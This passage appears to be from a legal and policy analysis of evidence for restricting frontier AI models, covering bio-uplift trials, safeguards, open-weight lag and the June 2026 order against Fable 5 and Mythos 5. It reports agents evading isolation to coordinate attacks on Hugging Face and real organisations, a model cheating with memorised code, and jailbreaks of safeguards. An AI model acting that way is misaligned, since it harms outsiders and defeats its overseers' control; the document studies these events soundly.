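More recent results point the same way, but nearly all come from work on paper or on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three such tasks, including the design of DNA fragments, and every agent beat the median human expert on all three. *Section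 2*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's April tests, reports a trial in which participants planning virology work made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6.

Scientists disagree about how much of this would carry over to a laboratory. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, so inexperience is weak protection. Experts quoted in *AI让生物武器更易研发*, a report in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, say that ordinary people still cannot easily make biological weapons, because the work requires some expertise, as well as equipment and materials worth tens of thousands of dollars. Both could be right, since a barrier can stop most people but not the few who persist.

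In the newest trial, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compared novices who used Beam with novices who used Kimi K3, a rival Chinese model. Participants had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus and did no laboratory work. Reflection acknowledged the small sample and an outlier, but concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. A small, noisy sample supports only a weaker conclusion, and a comparison between two models cannot show whether both are more helpful than a search engine.

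Better evidence would be affordable. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and helped run the laboratory trial, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million and says most costs of such trials are fixed. A government that wanted to keep a biological capability from everyone but one holder could hardly claim that it could not afford a 640-person trial.

Time is a bigger obstacle, since a team of four spent more than a year on the trial and four new frontier models appeared while it was running. METR proposes new trials about every six months, and accepts the risk in between because a developer can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts. It points out that this reasoning fails for irreversible releases. METR also notes that the trial tested only novices. A government worried about trained biologists would need a different trial, which would be harder to run because experts are difficult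 to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define.

### Incidents in 2026

Incidents provide a different kind of evidence because they happen to real victims. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was using in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An independent investigation that METR published in August found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another, had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents had mainly been trying to figure out how the test was scored.

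Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, Anadolu Agency reported. In a routine hacking test at AISI, agents also took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI published an analysis in October of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved this way.

These cases should satisfy a court that the problem is real, since AI agents attacked outsiders whom nobody had told them to attack. But nobody has linked the cases to deaths or to the failure of essential services, so a court would still need a reason to think that a similar escape could cause a catastrophe. The number of incidents is not enough, because nobody has published how many tests ended without an incident.

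Simulations can show how often a model behaves dangerously under test conditions. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported that, with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off, Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. A court could use this as evidence that the danger is growing, but only for models without those safeguards.

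The incidents also fit poorly with the argument for excluding the public. In each case the agents belonged to a leading developer or a government institute, the kinds of organisation that would hold a capability under concentrated control. The incidents are strong evidence for stricter rules on how these organisations test their models, but not for the claim that outsiders are more dangerous.

There is less evidence of people misusing models for biology. Lianhe Zaobao reports that Anthropic disclosed five violations of its rules that could have supported work on biological weapons, such as analysis of how to make a human virus more infectious. All the users were researchers outside the United States, and Anthropic banned their accounts. The cases show that people with scientific training ask for this kind of help, but not that any of them intended to build a weapon, because legitimate virus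 research can involve the same questions. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen.

### What developers say about their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic know more about their models than any outsider, and both have announced that a model has crossed one of their danger thresholds. OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk on its scale. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first model at that level. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework reserved "Critical" for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Such attacks would go well beyond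 those on AISI's simulated networks, which had no defenders.

Anthropic defines two levels of AI capability for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts whose skills are the main obstacle to developing a new one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also published on 1 September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Because of the recent incidents in cyber tests, it also raised its estimate of the risk that a model acting against its developers' intentions would cause a catastrophe, from very low to low.

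A court would want to know how the companies reached these conclusions, and their reliance on self-reporting is a weakness. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations itself, and it also defines the thresholds, chooses the tests and interprets the results. When a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the danger range on a test of influence campaigns, Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed to have reached its ceiling and used simulated people. That judgment may well be right, but an outsider cannot easily check it. Outside checks used to be even rarer. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, had reported a trial of biological uplift with human participants, and its groups had only 8 to 10 people.

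It is hard to tell whether companies overstate or understate the danger of their own models. A company that admits its model is dangerous risks losing customers and inviting regulation, which makes the admission more credible. But the admission also advertises the model's power, and it can help a company that would benefit from rules its smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

If a developer challenged an American order restricting its model, the government could use the company's published findings against it, because courts generally admit an opposing party's own statements. The findings would be weaker evidence against a hospital or university that had lost access to the model, since it did not make those statements and could ask to see the data.

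Companies have good reason to set their thresholds cautiously. OpenAI can treat a model as dangerous because it can't rule the danger out, since a mistake would mainly cost it some sales. A government that bans the model for everyone based on the same statement treats a precaution as proof of danger. It also gives other developers a reason to test less or write vaguer reports. Officials could avoid this by using a company's finding as grounds to order an independent test, and then relying on that test in court.

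### What forecasters expect

Since nobody has observed an AI-assisted pandemic, a government will probably ask experts how likely one is. The laboratory trial made it possible to check how well such experts predict. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict them, including 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions in many fields.

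| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate predictions, although the groups were small and the differences between groups are uncertain. Expertise in viruses evidently does not make someone good at predicting what beginners will manage to do, so a court should ask an expert witness about past forecasts as well as qualifications.

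The forecasters also estimated the chance that in 2028 people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

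Parry and colleagues asked how the results of a future trial would affect estimates of the annual risk of an outbreak. With 5% of the internet group succeeding, the median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group also succeeded and 0.7% if 25% did. If an outbreak killed 100,000 people, the extra 0.4 percentage points would amount to 400 more expected deaths a year. These estimates give a court a rough idea of how much a fivefold increase in laboratory success would matter, but they are opinions about a hypothetical result, and they include the risk of laboratory accidents unrelated to AI.

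### Proving a danger that has never materialised

Waiting for a catastrophe is useless as a standard of proof, partly because one may not happen for years even when the annual risk is high. Suppose the true risk is 2% a year, ten times the strictest limit in the invented example of the three measures. Ten years without a catastrophe would still be likely (0.98¹⁰, or about 82%). To be 95% confident from experience alone that the risk was below 0.2% a year, a government would need about 1,500 years without a catastrophe. The absence of an AI-assisted pandemic so far is therefore very weak evidence that the risk is tolerable.

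A government can instead divide the risk into parts and measure those it can. The yearly risk is roughly the number of serious attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. Two attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, give a yearly risk of 0.2%. A model that doubles the chance of success adds 0.2 percentage points, as much as the strictest limit in the invented example allows in total. The 2025 laboratory trial would probably have missed a doubling, so its null result does not rule one out.

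A court can reasonably demand proof only where someone could supply it. A government can test whether a model performs a dangerous task, whether people do better with it than without it, and whether an equally good model is already public, so it should have to prove these things with recent evidence. No experiment can show how many people would attempt mass murder, so a court should accept an estimate of that number if the government states the estimate's range and the assumptions behind it.

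How sure a court should be before it lets a restriction stand depends on the cost of being wrong. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, L the loss if it is real and the state does nothing, and C the loss if the state restricts the model needlessly. On average, restricting is better when:

p > C ÷ (C + L)

If the loss from inaction is 20 times the loss from a needless restriction, the state should act once p exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. The loss from inaction is smaller if the developer can withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble. If it is only twice the loss from a needless restriction, the state should wait until p exceeds a third. The state therefore needs less proof to restrict an open-weight release, which the developer cannot withdraw. When the two losses are equal, p must exceed one half, which is close to the rule in *Playboy* that a tie goes to the speaker.

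If L is human extinction, almost any p satisfies the formula, so a government could justify any restriction by imagining a bad enough outcome. Requiring the government to prove the measurable parts first would prevent this, because it could not appeal to the size of a disaster until it had shown that the model helps to cause one. The formula also treats C as fixed, although C grows with the number of people a restriction excludes and the time it lasts. Evidence that justifies delaying an open-weight release for three months while researchers run a trial may therefore be far too weak to justify giving one holder exclusive control for ten years.

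## What evidence would show that milder measures fail and exclusive control works

Evidence that a capability is dangerous justifies some response, but not any particular one. To defend exclusive control, a government would have to show how much risk would remain under each milder measure, and how much less would remain if only one holder had the capability. Researchers know a fair amount about safeguards and about how quickly rivals catch up with the leading models, less about vetted access, and very little about licences. Nearly all their measurements concern hacking, so they would be weak evidence in a dispute over biology.

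### Safeguards on public models

Developers who run a model on their own servers train it to refuse harmful requests, screen questions and answers with separate programs, and close the accounts of people who misuse it. In 2024 Anthropic invited outside testers to defeat screening programs that blocked questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody found one method that worked on most of the questions, but the programs also refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic then built a lighter version, which raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points. In a public challenge early in 2025, the safeguards stopped nearly everyone, but four skilled participants got through all eight stages.

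Safeguards on open-weight models are much easier to bypass. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so a court should want a neutral body to repeat the test.

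When testers never get past a safeguard, the strength of that evidence depends on how many times they tried. If 100 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3%, and at that rate someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer that hosts its model can close that person's account long before the hundredth attempt, but nobody can cut off someone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

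How well safeguards work also depends on the kind of request. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, sent 30 openly malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of them, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. A government could therefore make the safeguards look strong or useless by choosing which of these results to quote.

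*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) similarly reports that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting any of the exploits or attacks the testers requested.

These findings would probably persuade a court that safeguards are not a sufficient alternative to restricting a dangerous open-weight model. They don't show the same for a hosted model, because under *Ashcroft* the government would have to show that the hosted model's safeguards work less well than its own rule. Evidence that experts occasionally bypass those safeguards isn't enough to show this.

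### Vetted access

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest test of vetted access so far. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from sale (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Only selected organisations could use it, and only for defence. OpenAI also requires organisations to register before they can use its models that are best at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

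Z.ai chose a much shorter period of exclusive access. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that the company would give selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 while withholding the weights for two weeks.

Glasswing's benefits are easy to count. Fasano and colleagues say its members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

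Access to Mythos Preview explains only part of the increase. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also credits the engineers' improved methods for directing the models and filtering out false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, had already found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks, and Anthropic says Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers can find many of the same bugs without such models, although it relies partly on a security firm that sells a rival product.

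To judge whether vetting works, a court would need to know how many approved users broke the rules, how many accounts thieves took over, and how soon anyone noticed. A count of repaired bugs doesn't show any of this. Even a clean record would be limited evidence. If 50 organisations used a model for five months without a known misuse, that would equal about 21 years of use by one organisation, and the true rate could still be as high as one misuse per organisation every seven years. If some misuse went undetected, the rate could be higher still.

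A government that claims vetting has failed faces the same shortage of evidence. The best figures would come from developers' logs, which a regulator could demand. A government that had never asked for them would therefore have a weak case under *McCullen*.

### Licences and audits

The United States has had a licensing rule for model weights since January 2025, but nobody knows how well it works. The National Law Review explains that the AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models (models whose weights the developer keeps private). Officials were to presume refusal for exports outside a short list of allied countries. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it never removed the rule from the regulations. There is therefore no evidence of how many applications officials would refuse, how long decisions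 would take, or whether weights would stay where the licence allowed them.

Audits have no track record either, because the New York and Illinois laws start in 2027. Voluntary testing shows that outside checks can be quick. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested the model on a selection of tasks and published their assessment on 23 July. A regulator could therefore have had the main results before the release became irreversible, but neither institute had the power to delay the release.

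The White House also reviews some frontier models for cyber risk under a voluntary framework. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026) reports that the framework seems to leave out open-weight models. If so, officials don't review open-weight models even though, unlike closed models, they can't be withdrawn after release.

The government has barely tried official checks before release, a milder measure, on the models they would suit best. To show that such checks fail, a government would need cases in which testers missed a danger that appeared later, or in which a developer passed the tests and then lost control of the model's weights.

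### How far behind open-weight models are

The suitability of exclusive control depends on whether it keeps a capability away from other people, and for how long. Researchers estimate this from the lag between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses an index that combines many benchmarks to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. AISI measured the lag on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The newest estimate for hacking is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), also published by Epoch AI.

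| Who measured it | Open-weight model | Kind of ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Leading models of the time | General | About 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
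| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates disagree about the trend. AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months seen through most of 2025, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) said the general lag had widened slightly since October. Both could be right, because they measure different abilities.

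Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, criticises CAISI and Epoch AI for running every model in the same simple set-up rather than in the coding tools that developers train their models to use. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may overstate the gap if the testers rent open-weight models from companies that run them badly.

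The most important disagreement is over GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues consider it comparable to Mythos Preview, which would put the lag at about five months. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. The test uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Barry, using a wider index, places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed.

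Near-parity on one benchmark is weak evidence that a rival has caught up, because its model may have memorised published exploits, which would help it with old flaws more than new ones. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security firm Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios. In a separate test, the model had reproduced memorised code in about 80% of the successes that Irregular examined.

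Attackers also don't need a model as good as the best one. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, the open-weight Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. But Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, less than four months after Anthropic announced the first model to do so. Open-weight models may therefore be able to do some damage sooner than they can match the leading models' performance.

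Attackers start work quickly once a model's weights are public. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and by 25 June hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past its safeguards, a security consultant told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

None of these figures apply to biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking results. An index of general ability is a poor substitute because it doesn't measure whether a model helps a novice in a laboratory.

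### How much time exclusivity buys

If other people obtain a comparable capability after L months, a lone holder keeps the capability exclusive for at most about L months. Suppose exclusive control reduces the yearly risk by Δr while it lasts, compared with the next mildest measure. The most it can gain is then:

total reduction in risk ≤ Δr × L ÷ 12

At the invented example's rate of 0.1 percentage points a year, AISI's range of 4 to 7 months gives a total reduction of 0.03 to 0.06 points. A law that made the holder's position permanent would therefore impose a lasting burden for a benefit that ends within a year.

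Defenders of exclusive control can reasonably reply that the holder can keep building better models. If every new model stays exclusive, the public is always L months behind, and the benefit doesn't end when a rival matches the first model. AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which gives a rough idea of the size of this lead. With a four-month lag, the holder's models could complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as the public's models could, and with a seven-month lag, about 2.8 times as long.

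The value of that lead depends on the kind of danger. If attacks get steadily worse as models complete longer tasks, keeping the public L months behind reduces the harm every year. But if the danger begins at a threshold, such as the first model that lets a novice make a pandemic virus, the public still reaches it L months after the holder, so the lead only delays the danger.

The lag also depends on which developer is catching up. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and in AISI's tests GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones as often as the April version of Mythos Preview had. A restriction on Anthropic alone would have delayed access to comparable capabilities by about two weeks. A statute covering every American developer could extend that delay to several months, the lag for open-weight models, because the developers that publish the strongest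 ones are Chinese.

To extend exclusive control further, the restriction would also have to reach foreign developers. The AI Diffusion Rule was one attempt to do this. According to the National Law Review, it applied American export rules to model weights trained anywhere in the world if the developer used a facility built around American chips. A government that relied on such a rule would need evidence that foreign developers obeyed it, and the Diffusion Rule provides none because it has not been enforced.

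Exclusivity might also lengthen the lag by itself. Some developers train their models on the answers of stronger ones, which is called distillation, and they can't do this with a model they can't query. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind at hacking. Barry's lag of 6 to 7 months for hacking, compared with Epoch AI's 4 months for general ability, fits that explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that Chinese developers put less effort into hacking until recently. GLM-5.3 is weak evidence against the distillation explanation, because Z.ai improved the model's hacking by letting it practise on tasks, which requires no access to a rival's model.

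Exclusive control would still pass the suitability test in most courts, since a delay of a few months advances the aim to some degree. The short delay matters more at the balancing stage, where the court weighs it against what people lose because of exclusive control.

### What a few months can repair

Even a short delay helps if defenders use it. AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for those who have access to the best closed models. Anthropic's Glasswing members had almost five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights, and the Firefox repairs show what a well-staffed team can do in one month.

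But finding a flaw protects users only once they install the repair. In a report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's code but had not yet sent to users. For six releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim and cost about $1,000 each. A repair can therefore help attackers until users receive it, and the more flaws defenders fix at once, the more fixes attackers can study.

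Suppose defenders have a five-month head start and find two flaws in the first month, one in a browser and one in hospital equipment, and the developers publish both repairs in the second. The browser updates itself, so most users are protected within weeks, before attackers have a comparable model. The hospital has to test every update to its medical equipment and might not install the repair until the eighth month. For three months, its attackers would have both a strong model and a published repair that helps them find the flaw. A critic of open release quoted by The Next Web makes the same point, that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

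Much of the value of the head start also depends on vetted access. Mozilla was able to make its repairs because Anthropic gave it access. A holder that gave nobody else access could still search other people's software and report what it found, as Anthropic did when Claude discovered more than 500 unknown flaws in open-source programs. But the holder would lack Mozilla's knowledge of Firefox and its improved methods, and Mozilla considered those methods one of the two main reasons for its progress. Replacing vetted access with exclusive control would therefore probably slow the repairs that make the delay worthwhile.

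### What exclusion costs

To answer the balance question, a government must weigh these gains against the losses to people who cannot use the capability and the harm that the holder might do. Few of these losses have been quantified.

| Cost | Best available measurement | What a court would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders lose a better tool | Mozilla's monthly fixes rose about 14-fold after it gained access, for several reasons | The flaws that similar projects without access failed to find |
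| Users lose cheaper models, if the rule covers open weights | In AISI's tests, an average task cost $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2 | How much work people give up at the higher price |
| Researchers lose access | None | Projects they delayed or abandoned |
| Customers move to rivals with weaker safeguards | Market shares, which show no cause | How many moved because of the restriction |
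| The holder makes mistakes | Disclosed break-ins during tests in 2026 | How many tests ended without one |
| The holder abuses its power | None | Independent records of what it used the capability for |

The price comparison covers only tasks that both models solved every time. AISI also found a much larger gap between Opus 4.5, at $12.50 a task, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at $0.28. These prices are based on the developers' published rates, and AISI warns that the real cost of running an open-weight model may differ. Still, a small security team that lost access to open-weight models could pay more than twice as much for the same result, and perhaps far more.

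Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai defended its release policy by arguing that advanced cyber-defence tools should be available to smaller teams and open-source developers, not only to customers of a few closed models. Z.ai profits from that argument, but the July break-in at Hugging Face supports it. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Under an exclusive-holder rule that also banned open-weight models, Hugging Face would have had to ask the holder for help during the attack, and the holder could easily have been OpenAI.

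Customers who lose access may also turn to riskier models, which would undermine the restriction's aim. *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (South China Morning Post, 2026) described an opening for Chinese developers when the June order cut off Fable 5. According to the National Law Review, Chinese models handled roughly 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, in mid-2026. But they had been gaining ground for 18 months, so the figure doesn't show the order's effect. It would be better to track the customers who lost Fable 5 and count how many came back when access returned.

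Developers disclosed several break-ins in 2026, so there is some evidence about the holder's own mistakes. Abuse of power is much harder to measure, because a holder that used a hacking model against journalists or political rivals would try to hide it. A court could not estimate that risk from the holder's own assurances, but it could look at how often an outside inspector has read the holder's logs and what the inspector found. Without such inspections, the court has no good reason to treat the risk as zero, as an estimate that omits it does.

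### The comparison nobody has run

Nobody has yet used the same measurements to compare one capability under safeguards, under vetted access and under the control of a single holder. Researchers have often compared models with each other, but the necessity test requires comparing these three arrangements. Part of that comparison could be a randomised trial, and the cost would be modest for a government that already funds AI testing.

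The first part would measure what defenders lose without direct access. Suppose a custodian runs a restricted hacking model on its own servers, and 60 organisations that maintain important software pass its checks. It admits 20 immediately, 20 after two months and 20 after four, choosing the order by lot. While an organisation waits, the custodian uses the model to search that organisation's software and reports the flaws it finds. For the first two months, the trial compares 20 organisations under vetted access with 40 under an exclusive holder that shares its findings. Independent engineers would rate the flaws and count how many repairs reached users. If the two groups did equally well, excluding defenders would do little harm, and the case for a single holder would be stronger than it looks now.

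The second part would measure misuse. Independent teams would attack each arrangement with the same budget and time. They would try to get forbidden help from a public version with safeguards. To test vetted access, they would apply under false identities and try to take over approved accounts. To test exclusive control, they would act as intruders and dishonest employees. They would work on isolated networks, and an attempt would succeed if the team got the model to complete a specified attack there before anyone stopped it. For biology, the teams would ask for help with harmless stand-ins, as in the 2025 laboratory trial.

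The formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of attempts needed. To tell a success rate of 20% from one of 10%, researchers would need:

n = 7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 196

The trial would need about 200 attempts against each arrangement, which is feasible. It could then detect a large difference between vetted access and an exclusive holder but might miss a small one, since distinguishing a 2% success rate from a 1% rate would take about 2,300 attempts per arrangement. This limit is reasonable because a court should be slow to uphold the most restrictive measure for a difference that does not show up in 200 serious attempts.

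A third part would use past events. The release of GLM-5.3 in late summer 2026 gave attackers a strong open-weight model, several months after some software companies received early access to Mythos Preview through Glasswing. Researchers could count successful attacks on these members' software and on similar software made by outsiders, before and after the release. Suppose attacks rose from 10 to 15 a month on the members' software and from 10 to 30 on the outsiders'. Early access would then seem to have prevented about 15 attacks a month. The comparison would be imperfect because Anthropic chose members whose software was important, and attackers may prefer the same targets.

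The government would have to publish its level of protection, and the difference in success rates that would justify a single holder, before it saw any results. Otherwise it could set the limit to suit the arrangement it preferred. If vetted access let through 12% of attempts and the exclusive holder 10%, the government should choose vetted access. If the figures were 30% and 3%, it would have the evidence that defenders of exclusive control have so far lacked, and the excluded organisations would have to argue that 30% was tolerable or that better vetting would lower it.

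The main difficulty is that admitting three groups over four months and then counting their repairs would take about as long as open-weight models take to catch up, so the results might arrive when the restriction no longer had much effect. A government could avoid this by recruiting the organisations and attack teams in advance and starting the trial on the day a developer finished a dangerous model. Until the results came in, the model would run only on the custodian's servers, so the custodian could still cut off any user.

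## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, tested step by step

Governments usually have to act before anyone has run such a comparison. In June 2026, less than a week after Anthropic launched two models, the U.S. Commerce Department issued an order that removed both from the market. Most of what the public knows about the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had the most to lose, and much of the rest comes from officials defending their decision.

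### From release to return

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it for defence. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

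Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it and said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

The government and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not explain the threat.

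Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, the company switched off both models for everyone that evening. The department did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did four days later.

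In a second letter on 26 June, seen by Axios (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026), Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had added a screening program that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The screening also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Mythos 5 returned only for the US organisations the government had approved.

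### Why the legal grounds were new

Lutnick cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. He also cited a regulation that lets the department tell a company it needs a licence because its product might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. These notices, known as "is informed" letters, take effect without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department sends them fairly regularly about chip exports to China, but had never sent one this broad.

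Many lawyers doubted that using a model remotely is an export. When someone asks Fable 5 a question, the model runs on Anthropic's servers and the user receives only the answer. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, points out that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the export rules to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

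Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner living in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to their home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department's rules exclude access that is only potential from this definition. They also exclude object code, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Fable 5's users receive even less, because they never get any part of the model.

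The government could answer that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests another argument, that a dangerous answer is itself controlled technology because it helps someone make or use cyberattack tools. He called the legal framework plausible on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The published letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled product that their answers might help build. His theory would fit an order limited to dangerous answers much better.

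The Act exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary judicial review of government agencies. A challenger would therefore have to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

### What the order was for, and what proof officials offered

Keeping cyberattack tools from hostile intelligence services is clearly a legitimate aim, but the administration described its purpose in two ways. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that Chinese, Russian or other military-intelligence users would obtain the models. A day later, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, wrote that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable 5. He said the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the order once Anthropic fixed the problem, Tom's Hardware reported.

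Both explanations could be true, since a foreign service could use the jailbreak too. But a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards is no reason to withdraw Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get past and a short list of known users.

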